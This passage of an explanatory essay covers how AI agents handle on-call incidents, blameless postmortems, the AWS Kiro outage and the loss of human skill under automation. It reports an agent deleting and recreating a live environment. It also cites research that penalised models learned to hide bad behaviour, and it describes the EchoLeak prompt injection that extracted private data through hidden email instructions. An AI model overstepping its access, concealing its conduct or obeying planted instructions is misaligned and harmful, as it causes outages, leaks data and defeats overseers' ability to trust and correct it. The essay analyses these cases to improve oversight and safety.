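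Eleven days earlier, Long had made a related argument for read-only access during incidents. She said that any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too, and that responders shouldn't have to unwind "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed."

### A design that answers part of the objection

A company can address much of Hochstein's scenario without relying on the agent to know its limits:

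| What Hochstein expects | What would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agents keep trying | Other software withdraws their permission to make changes after one failure | The first attempt does the damage |
| People join too late | The page goes out with the first risky attempt | The engineer still needs time to understand the fault |
| People inherit the agents' changes | Agents make one change at a time and record how to undo it | Some changes can't be undone, or undoing them causes a new failure |
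| People have to fight the agents | Acknowledging the page pauses every agent on the incident | Other automation, such as software that adds servers, keeps reacting |

On the checkout night, the agent would restart the service and page the engineer at 03:05. When the errors returned, it would lose its permission to change anything. The engineer would then have only one change by the agent to account for, the restart, and would have a stop control like Google's if other agents were involved.

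The design works less well if the agent's action appears to succeed. Suppose the agent raises the pool limit and the checkout recovers, but the extra connections slowly starve another service. That service raises an alert, a second agent responds, and neither agent has failed. Under limits on attempts, these events would count as one success and one new incident, while an engineer would see a single fault spreading. A shared record of recent changes would help the second agent if it looked for a cause outside its own service.

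The design also can't make the incidents that reach people any easier. If agents handle the routine ones, people will mostly get those that an agent has already failed to resolve.

Read-only access would prevent Hochstein's scenario, but the agent would have to ask the engineer every time. If the shop's agent is wrong 2% of the time, the earlier figures give an average cost of $4,000 per incident when it acts alone and $11,700 when it always asks. The extra $7,700 is worth paying if one incident in a thousand would otherwise become the kind Hochstein describes and cost more than $7.7 million. A bank or an airline could lose that much in a night, though a small shop is very unlikely to.

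## Blameless postmortems when an agent acted

When an agent makes an incident worse, people still have to work out how that happened. Suppose at 03:05 the shop's agent relies on the outdated wiki and proposes a pool limit of 400. The engineer, half asleep, approves it. The checkout takes all 200 connections the database allows, and every other service using the database fails.

On Monday the team could accurately write that the AI made a mistake, or that the engineer should have read the request more carefully, but neither statement would correct the wiki or prevent the agent from requesting 400 connections again.

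### Where blameless review comes from

*Postmortem Culture*, another chapter of Google's reliability book, traces blameless review to aviation and healthcare, where mistakes can kill people. Much of the theory comes from Sidney Dekker, who studies human error in aviation. His *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* cites research by Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones just after the Second World War, which found that pilots confused the flap and landing gear handles because they looked and felt alike and were in the same place. Punishing a pilot for pulling the wrong handle would have left the next pilot with the same problem.

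Dekker calls the opposite approach the "bad apple theory", which assumes that the system is safe and that companies keep it safe by getting rid of unreliable people. An early edition of his *Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes a private jet that pitched so violently during its descent that seven passengers without seatbelts died. The pilots had dismissed a warning light and hadn't switched on the seatbelt sign, and they faced charges. But the light had been on for four months, and the cockpit had no checklist for it.

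John Allspaw brought these ideas to software in 2012 at Etsy, an online marketplace. His *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, on Kitchen Soap, explains that engineers who contributed to an accident describe what they did, saw, expected and assumed, and nobody punishes them for it. Google took a similar approach. Its chapter describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He rolled it back quickly, and his colleagues gave him two bonuses.

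The method depends on two premises:

1. People report more about a failure when they don't expect punishment.
2. What they did made sense to them at the time, given what they knew.

Allspaw supports the premise about punishment by describing a plausible cycle, but he gives no figures. A company punishes an engineer, the others stop volunteering details, managers learn less about how the work is actually done, and hidden weaknesses cause more failures. Dekker goes further and calls it an illusion that anyone can punish and learn at the same time. That is probably too strong, since a company could dismiss a saboteur and still fix the weakness the saboteur used.

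### Who has something to fear when an agent fails

Fear of punishment can still keep information out of a postmortem when an agent acted, because people wrote the agent's instructions, set its permissions, and approved the change. The agent itself has no job to lose, and the software around it can record every step. But the most useful thing the shop's engineer could tell the review is "I had approved the last thirty requests without any trouble, so I didn't read this one." No log contains that, and the engineer will admit it only if it is safe to do so.

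Companies can, without meaning to, make it harder for engineers to admit that they let an AI tool work unsupervised. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), in the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. An engineer there who made this admission would have to report both their own lapse and a problem with something management was promoting. Companies that sell agents also have a motive to blame their customers' settings rather than the agent.

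Something like punishment can also make the agent's own record less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research showing that developers who penalize a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide its bad behavior. The effect resembles Allspaw's cycle, but it doesn't require the model to be afraid. The warning applies more to companies that train models than to the shop.

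### Whether the agent's action made sense

Dekker calls the other premise the local rationality principle, which holds that people do reasonable things given their tools, knowledge, goals and the pressures on them. Applying it to an agent means examining the agent's inputs, which is usually the right place to start. The wiki gave a limit of 500, so a pool of 400 was a sensible proposal.

But the premise only partly applies to agents, because Google's version also assumes that everyone involved had good intentions. A reviewer shouldn't assume the equivalent about an agent, which may have exceeded its instructions or followed text that an attacker planted in a log.

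An agent may also do the wrong thing when its inputs were adequate. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same input can produce a good action one time and a bad one the next. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* (2026), a practitioner's essay, compares asking why an agent failed to asking why a coin came up tails. It recommends asking a question of Allspaw's instead, "How was this possible?" The shop can't do much about one unlucky output, but it can investigate why nothing blocked a limit of 400.

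### Cause, responsibility, accountability and liability

Reviews often go wrong because people use these words interchangeably.

| Term | Question | Answer for the failed change |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What would have prevented the failure if it had been different? | The wiki page, the agent's proposal, the approval, and the missing check on the limit |
| Responsibility | Whose job was it? | The database team keeps the wiki up to date, and the on-call engineer approves changes |
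| Accountability | Who must explain what happened and see that it is put right? | The manager who decided to let the agent make changes |
| Liability | Who must pay compensation or face a legal penalty? | Perhaps the shop or the vendor, depending on the contract and the law |

The agent can be a cause, but it doesn't make sense in the other rows. It can write an explanation, but it can't promise that anything will change or face consequences if everything stays the same.

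Dekker shows how easily people move from one row to the next. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed after taking off from Miami, killing 110 people, because oxygen generators in its hold had caught fire. Maintenance workers had loaded the generators without safety caps, which were not available in Miami. Once investigators described the cause as the workers' decision, the workers seemed responsible, and prosecutors charged them.

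Approvers are at particular risk of being given responsibility without authority. The shop's engineer was supposed to stop a bad change, but at 03:05 could only accept or refuse a plan that somebody else's software had written. Calling that engineer responsible doesn't explain how they were supposed to know the database's limit.

People are still accountable under blameless review. At Etsy, the engineers closest to a mistake help decide on the remedy and teach their colleagues how to avoid the same mistake. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability."

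### Two labels that stop an investigation

Dekker objects to "human error" as a conclusion because it lets the investigator end the investigation. Tracing the causes further back reveals more of them, and only the investigator decides where to stop. He argues that newer terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" have the same effect, because investigators who use them judge people without explaining what they did.

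Blaming the AI can end a postmortem as prematurely as blaming a person. tianpan.co (2026) describes teams that give "the model produced an incorrect output" as both the incident and its root cause, then promise to monitor more carefully. A more technical version blames the prompt. *Why 'Fix the Prompt' Is a Root Cause Fallacy* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a team that rewrites a bad prompt within the hour and closes the ticket, then sees the same kind of failure in a different feature two weeks later. These examples don't measure how often this happens, but the pattern is familiar from reviews that blame whoever last edited a file.

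### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, something went wrong with Cost Explorer, the service AWS customers use to examine their cloud spending. Two months later, those arguing about the incident used both labels.

Four people familiar with the matter told Rosner-Uddin that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees added that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that the changes didn't need the usual approval from a second person. One senior employee described two outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable." Resolving production issues is an on-call agent's job, although Kiro wasn't strictly acting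 as one.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." The company said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorization by default. Afterwards, AWS introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

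Both sides therefore agree that Cost Explorer was disrupted in mainland China, that an AI tool was involved, and that AWS tightened its rules afterwards. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and GeekWire include further statements from AWS, which help separate the disputed claims from the questions Amazon hasn't answered.

| Point | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
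|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let an AI tool make changes unsupervised | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same trouble with any tool |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated the environment | Its public statements don't say |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief," with no figure |
| A second outage | AWS had an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | It happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS |

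The two explanations of the cause are compatible. The role let anyone using it delete the environment, and Kiro apparently used it to do so. If either had been missing, Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up, so both are causes.

Amazon's best point is that a person with that role could have made the same deletion by hand, but it can't call the AI's involvement "a coincidence" without knowing whether a person would have done so. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to compare how often people and agents make destructive mistakes when they have similar permissions and work.

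Blaming the agent is no better. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), an article in the AI Incident Database, begins its account of the outage with a decision by an AI bot and stresses that it was "not a human engineer." But people chose to use Kiro, gave it a role and decided how closely to watch it. The headline of Rosner-Uddin's article also makes the outage sound much larger than it was, though the text compares it with a far more serious AWS failure two months earlier.

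### What a blameless review would ask

A reviewer could accept every statement from both sides and still have most of the work to do.

| Statement | Questions |
|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | What had the engineers asked it to fix? What had it read that made deletion look reasonable? Could it tell that the environment was live? |
| The engineers let it work without intervening | Did Kiro ask for authorization? If so, what did the request show? If not, who had turned the requests off, and what were they finding tiresome about them? |
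| The role was broader than expected | Who expected something narrower? How long had the role been like that, and how many others are? |
| Nobody else had to approve the changes | Did the usual rule not cover AI tools, or did people have a way around it? |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | What made recovery so slow? |
| Peer review is now mandatory | Does it cover changes by agents? Does the reviewer see the plan, or only grant access? |

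A deletion explains why the outage began but not why it took 13 hours to end, and an argument over AI could easily distract from that second question. At PocketOS, too, most of the delay came after the agent had finished.

The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a peer under its peer review rule, or whether the rule meant production access for an agent. If the rule covers only access, a colleague could approve an engineer's role and never see what Kiro does with it.

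Amazon may have answered these questions privately, since it wrote an internal postmortem and has a long-standing review process called Correction of Error. But AWS publishes only about one full postmortem a year, by The Stack's count, so other companies have learned little from the case beyond the argument over whom to blame.

### The evidence to keep

Google's usual triggers for a postmortem include data loss, long outages, and any incident where the on-call engineer had to roll back a release or reroute traffic. If an agent does the rollback, a rule that mentions only engineers no longer applies. A company should count an agent's interventions the same way, or it will stop reviewing those incidents just as the agent begins handling them alone.

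Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors vary with the situation, such as the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the researchers stress that the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind. The outdated wiki is a contextual factor, and proposing 400 without checking the database is a cognitive error.

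Telling these apart takes records that the company must already have been keeping:

| Evidence | What it could settle about the failed change |
|---|---|
| Action trace, with what every tool returned | Whether the agent ever looked up the database's current limit |
| Instructions and stored lessons | Whether anything told it to rely on the wiki |
| Model version, settings and change log | Whether an upgrade had recently altered its behavior |
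| Permissions at that moment | Why nothing refused a limit of 400 |
| What the approver saw, and for how long | Whether the database's limit was on the screen |
| State of the system before and after | Which failures came from the change and which from the original fault |

The approver's screen is the easiest of these to forget because it isn't part of the agent. If the team saves only the agent's full analysis, a reviewer might find the database's limit on page three and conclude that the engineer ignored it, even though the engineer's phone showed only one line and a button.

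Missing records can leave investigators unsure how an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. From the public information, they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to recognize the instructions as hostile or had recognized them and followed them anyway, two faults that a developer would fix differently.

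Traces often contain customers' data, so companies have good reasons to delete them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some business customers. To review an incident discovered two months later, a company therefore needs its own copy. If it can't reconstruct what information the agent had, fixing that should be the main corrective action, according to tianpan.co.

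### Running the night again

An agent's failure has one advantage for a reviewer, which is that software can repeat it. Nobody can put the engineer back to bed and wake them fifty times with no memory of the earlier attempts. With an agent, the shop can restore the recorded inputs, disconnect the real systems, and see how often it makes the same proposal. It can then change one thing at a time. Suppose the results look like this:

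| Change to the replay | Runs out of 50 that propose 400 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | The agent would very likely do it again |
| The wiki page is gone | 1 | The page was a major cause |
| The database's current limit is in the context | 0 | A compulsory query would probably have prevented it |
| A newer model | 45 | An upgrade won't solve the problem |

Rare failures are harder to trace to a cause. Suppose the agent proposes 400 in 3 of 50 runs with the wiki page and in none of 50 without it. Even if the page had no effect, all three errors would fall in the same batch about one time in four. The shop would need several hundred runs with the page and several hundred without it to tell whether the page matters. Even with zero errors in 50 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, by the earlier formula.

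A replay also needs the same model version, settings and surrounding software, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. If the agent makes a query that it didn't make during the incident, the recording won't contain a response. The reviewer should stop the run there, since a replay with an invented response would no longer reproduce the original incident.

### Asking the agent why

An agent's explanation of its actions is sometimes right, but the reader can't tell from the explanation, so asking the agent for its reasons doesn't replace the investigation. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer, calls asking silly in *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess* (2026). He argues that a model has no special insight into its own workings, so when someone asks why it deleted a file, it writes a likely continuation of the conversation.

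An engineer's memory is also unreliable, and hindsight distorts it, but the engineer was there and may remember things nobody recorded, such as a doubt they dismissed. A model questioned after the incident has only the reviewer's question and the transcript, perhaps less of it than the reviewer has. If the question implies that the agent was reckless, the model may confess to recklessness because that answer fits the question. The "confession" in the title of Crane's account of PocketOS deserves caution for the same reason.

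Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because the earlier reasoning was part of the input to its later actions. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping this reasoning but warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Either kind of explanation is useful as a hypothesis. If the agent writes that it relied on the wiki page, the shop can test this by removing the page and rerunning the agent on that night's incident.

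### Postmortems written by AI

Agents also increasingly write the first draft of the postmortem. Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, gives Claude the incident's Slack channel, the meeting transcript and a template based mostly on Google's book. He used to hate assembling timelines and is glad to hand that over. The draft is readable and convincing, and he estimates that it gets him about 80% of the way to a finished postmortem.

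Claude's postmortems are weak on causes. Claude tends to settle on one, typically the rollout or the code change, when the real explanation includes all the processes that let it through. Claude also doesn't know the history of a ten-year-old system, such as why nobody tested the backup database. Much of that history was never written down, so a better model with the same documents would still miss it.

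In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), Hochstein accepts using AI to collect data but objects to using it to write reports. People often discover that they don't understand an incident only when they try to explain it in writing, and a generated draft lets them skip that step. The draft may include a false connection between two systems or miss a real one. It also won't include interviews, because the model doesn't talk to the people involved.

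He considers AI reports more dangerous than AI code or AI diagnosis. Code has tests, and a diagnosis either helps end the incident or doesn't, but nothing obvious happens when a postmortem is wrong. He is right about postmortems, but a wrong diagnosis can also go unnoticed. A restart based on a completely wrong theory can end the checkout incident for an hour, and the theory may then go into the postmortem as fact.

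Zalando, an online fashion retailer, used language models to look for patterns in thousands of postmortems that its engineers had written. Kolesnikov (2025) reports in *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* that early, small models made things up in as many as 40% of cases. One invented an incident involving Amazon's DynamoDB database because the name appeared in the title of a linked playbook. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, made up almost nothing, but about 10% of its results still blamed a technology that the postmortem merely mentioned. Newer models may do better, but these models were reading finished human reports, which is easier than working out the causes of a new incident.

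The project still cut the analysis from days to hours. It found a pattern of faulty settings for access to stored files, which led to automatic checks that Kolesnikov credits with preventing 25% of later datastore incidents. It also drew attention to badly configured connection pools. People checked every result at first and later a random 10% to 20%, and they still edit the final report.

OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) covers the Cost Explorer outage in a summary marked as AI-generated. The summary attributes two outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, but Rosner-Uddin reported that engineers had allowed Kiro's changes and that the earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer. The summary reads well, and a reader who hadn't seen the original article would have no reason to doubt it.

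Palcuie has seen unchecked documents like this spread through a company and cause what he calls a "loss of truth." If agents then treat these documents as lessons, the mistakes can mislead later investigations. His remedy is to have Claude insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure, and to treat the postmortem as unofficial until people have resolved every to-do. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it catches only the errors that Claude suspects, and agents are often confident when they are wrong.

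Datadog's *How We Optimized LLM Use for Cost, Quality, and Safety* describes a similar concern. Engineers at the monitoring company worried that users would mistake a draft for the finished postmortem and learn nothing, so they kept the postmortem's writers in control. An agent can reasonably assemble the timeline, with a link for every entry, while a person writes the explanation. That person also has to interview the approver and whoever set the agent's permissions, preferably before either has read the agent's version.

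### Correcting an agent

Companies often respond to a mistake by retraining whoever made it. Allspaw lists retraining alongside shaming and blaming in his cycle, because retraining treats the person as the defect. The nearest equivalent for an agent is adding a sentence to its instructions.

Unlike a training course, that sentence reaches every copy of the agent at once, and the shop can replay the incident to see whether it works. But an engineer who has taken down a database will remember it for years, while the agent will make the same proposal the next night unless somebody changes something. Usually only the vendor can retrain the model.

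Instructions also accumulate when people add one after each incident. Dekker describes airline captains who got tired of updating their manuals with a new procedure after every small incident and stopped doing it. An agent won't get tired of reading, but a long list of special cases can obscure or contradict the instructions that matter, and each special case covers only the failure that prompted it.

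The shop has several possible corrections, and they depend on different things:

| Correction | What has to go right next time |
|---|---|
| Tell the engineer to read more carefully | A tired person remembers the advice at 3 a.m. |
| Tell the agent not to trust the wiki | The model follows the instruction and recognizes other outdated pages |
| Correct the wiki page | Somebody updates it whenever the database changes |
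| Show the database's current limit in every approval request | The engineer compares two numbers |
| Have software refuse any total above that limit | The software reads the limit correctly |

Blocking the change in software is the strongest of these, and it would also stop an engineer who believed the wiki. Correcting the page is still worth five minutes. Similarly, narrowing the role that Kiro used would protect AWS better than the staff training it introduced after the outage, because a narrower role would limit any tool or person using it.

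The shop should then add the incident to the tests it runs before every model upgrade. A new model may not follow an instruction that the old one followed, and without the test nobody would find out until the pool filled up again.

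## How people keep the skill to catch an agent's errors

A company with an on-call agent still needs engineers who can reject a bad plan at 3 a.m., take over when the agent gives up, and work out afterwards what went wrong. Engineers have mostly learned these skills by handling incidents, and a good agent leaves them fewer to handle.

The work takes at least four skills, and routine incidents trained some of them much better than others:

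| Skill | On the checkout night | How routine incidents trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the system by hand | Restart the checkout or change the pool limit without the agent | Directly, through repetition |
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault | Notice that the pool began filling before the configuration change | Indirectly, by teaching engineers what normal telemetry looks like |
| Judging an agent's finding | See that the database can't supply 400 connections | Partly, because engineers judged each other's theories |
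| Leading a response | Decide who does what and keep managers informed | Hardly at all, because one engineer usually handles a routine incident alone |

Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, says he hasn't resolved what he calls "the learning problem". He wonders what an engineer has learned after Claude finds the failing code and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. He thinks senior responders got their skill from bad experiences and from watching colleagues debug, not from being smarter than other people. Junior engineers used to start with incidents that needed only a rollback, and he worries that without these they will be unprepared for a big one.

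An agent can make a newcomer look like an expert until the agent is wrong. One of Palcuie's colleagues, two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work, pointed Claude at a crash. Claude found the exact line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. But Palcuie also expects new colleagues to believe Claude when it mistakes a broken cache for a shortage of servers.

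### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with whatever remains.
2. Operators then have two jobs, which are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.
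3. Taking over requires skills and knowledge that fade without use. People also gain this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice.
4. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
5. An operator who hasn't been running the process doesn't know its current state. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow for that.
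6. People are also bad at monitoring, because their attention lapses when almost nothing happens. And the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do, which leaves them poorly placed to check it.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

The third and fourth premises apply to on-call work almost unchanged. The fifth is weaker than it was in 1983, because an agent can hand over a written account of what it has found and done. The sixth applies only in part. With alerts, nobody has to watch a dashboard all night, but someone still has to check the agent's conclusions.

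She also mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Most engineers who supervised agents in 2026 had likewise learned the job without agents. If her argument is right, the worst effects may take years to appear in on-call work.

### Shorter on average, longer when it matters

In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to on-call agents. He predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall but that complex incidents will take much longer, because engineers will have lost touch with their systems. Kalache, a former site reliability engineer at LinkedIn, now works at Rootly, which offers incident simulations, so he has a commercial interest in the training he recommends.

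He doesn't offer data for this, and the usual statistics can't test it. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, and an agent takes over the 80 routine ones:

| | Before the agent | With the agent, no loss of skill | With the agent, if Kalache is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 routine incidents | 30 minutes each | 5 minutes each | 5 minutes each |
| 20 complex incidents | 180 minutes each | 180 minutes each | 240 minutes each |
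| Average of all incidents | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Average of those people handle | 60 minutes | 180 minutes | 240 minutes |

The overall average improves even if he is right, so a manager who watches only that number would see a success. Removing the easy incidents is enough to triple the average for the ones people still handle, so that increase doesn't show that he is right.

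A fair test of whether engineers lose skill would compare complex incidents of similar difficulty before and after the company introduced the agent. The company would have to grade difficulty by factors other than how long the incident took, such as how many services were involved and whether a runbook existed. It should also give the agent to some teams later than others. Otherwise, if a large increase in AI-written code made incidents harder, the results could look like a loss of skill.

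The test also needs many incidents because their lengths vary widely. Suppose about two-thirds of complex incidents last between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical length. Reliably detecting an increase from 180 to 240 minutes would then take about 190 complex incidents before the change and 190 after it. A company with 20 a year would need more than nine years of records from each period. Only a very large company, or a vendor with many customers' records, could collect enough in a reasonable time.

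### Google's case against preserving manual skills

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, calling it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that can't scale. Google wants its engineers to design the limits on agents, curate the verified answers used to test them, and govern the agents' actions.

There is a good case for this, because people can't keep handling every failure by hand if developers produce four times as much code. An engineer who spends a day designing a limit on draining traffic protects the service every night, whoever is on call. Malik adds that when senior engineers leave, written playbooks preserve knowledge that used to exist only in their heads.

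Bainbridge had already answered the point about playbooks by arguing that procedures can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Google's system still relies on skilled engineers to take over from AI Operator and to verify the gold answers for its tests. As agents handle more incidents, fewer engineers will have recent experience deciding what the right answer was.

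Google's position is easier to accept if "manual intervention" means only the first of the four skills. Engineers don't need to remember the commands for draining a site if a safe tool can do it. But anyone who designs limits has to know how the system fails, and the paper doesn't explain how engineers will keep learning that.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model in which a company chooses how actively to involve a worker in a task that an AI does better. Involving the worker lowers output today but builds skill that the company may need later. As the AI improves, the company needs the worker less often, and the skill becomes harder to maintain.

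### The checkout night without an agent

If the company that supplies the agent's model has its own outage at 03:00, the monitoring software pages an engineer directly, and no agent has investigated the incident.

An engineer who has handled a dozen incidents by hand this year may never have seen a full connection pool. But they know where the telemetry is and what it normally looks like, and they would probably notice within a few minutes that requests were waiting for connections. They might also believe the outdated wiki and try to raise the pool limit to 400.

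An engineer who has spent the year designing limits might have written the rule that keeps all services within the database's maximum number of connections. They know the maximum is 200, and the software would reject a setting of 400 no matter who entered it. But they haven't investigated a live failure for ten months, and they could take an extra 15 minutes to discover that the connection pool is full. At $1,000 a minute in failed checkouts, that delay would cost $15,000.

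Google's approach protects the shop better than Bainbridge's against a harmful change, but less well against a long outage. The shop should build the limits first, since they work however tired or unskilled the engineer is. It could also keep a second agent that runs on another company's model. That may well be cheaper than training people, but it won't help with a fault that neither agent can solve.

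### Pilots kept their hands and lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two practiced at least sometimes with all the flying aids off, yet the group's control of the aircraft was mostly intact.

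The pilots did worse at the thinking the computers usually did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position and noticing failed instruments. None of them practiced navigating without the flight computer. When they flew the arrival by hand along the computer's route, they missed about 10% of their assigned altitudes, by an average of 700 to 1,000 feet. When they had to navigate for themselves, they missed 16%, by an average of 4,686 feet.

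Sharing a task with the automation could also be harder than doing all of it. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds if they steered by hand with the automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 if they controlled both the steering and the throttle by hand.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses. A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues gives clearer evidence about cause. Researchers trained pilots to a high standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognize abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

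If on-call skills fade the same way, engineers will remember how to restart a service long after they have become slow at working out whether they should. In the 2014 study, pilots' minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time with all automation off. How often their minds wandered under automation was associated with how well they did on the mental tasks. Engineers who follow an agent's investigation closely might therefore keep some of the skill, while those who only glance at its conclusion probably wouldn't.

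### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centers that introduced an AI that points out possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

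The study wasn't a randomized trial, and patients or seasons may have differed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. It also notes that the number of growths found per examination and the detection of advanced ones didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

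A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which wasn't significantly different from their starting rate.

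The results may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so they were practicing without it every day. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But their data don't rule out a loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

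An on-call engineer whose agent fails for one night is in the same position as the Polish doctors. The skill might return after a few weeks of regular practice, but the engineer needs it that night.

### Programmers who let the AI fix the errors

Junior engineers still have to acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

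The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to on-call work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
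| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who had the AI do their debugging learned the least and took the longest. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

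Larger studies show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later work without it, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In another trial it describes, of 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI, mainly among those who had asked it to explain concepts.

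Two further studies support the same conclusion but show only associations. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was no longer available, and they requested it more often when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of AI use to slower improvement among most of them, but not among those on elite competition teams.

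An on-call agent investigates before anyone asks, so getting help takes almost no effort, and it delivers a solution by default. On this evidence, that is a poor way to teach a new engineer.

### Errors that seldom come up

Even a skilled engineer may miss an error because errors are rare. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Keeping a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

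Reading an agent's report is a different task, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply, but the thing to catch is rare here too. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time and an engineer reads 24 of its findings a year, the engineer will see a wrong one about every two years, and it is hard to stay suspicious for that long.

A better agent can be safer even if engineers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one agent is wrong 10% of the time and engineers catch 70% of its errors, so 3% of its findings are wrong and get through. If a better agent is wrong 2% of the time and engineers catch only 30% of its errors, 1.4% get through. The company has fewer bad outcomes, but waking someone for an approval does less good because the catch rate in the paging rule has dropped.

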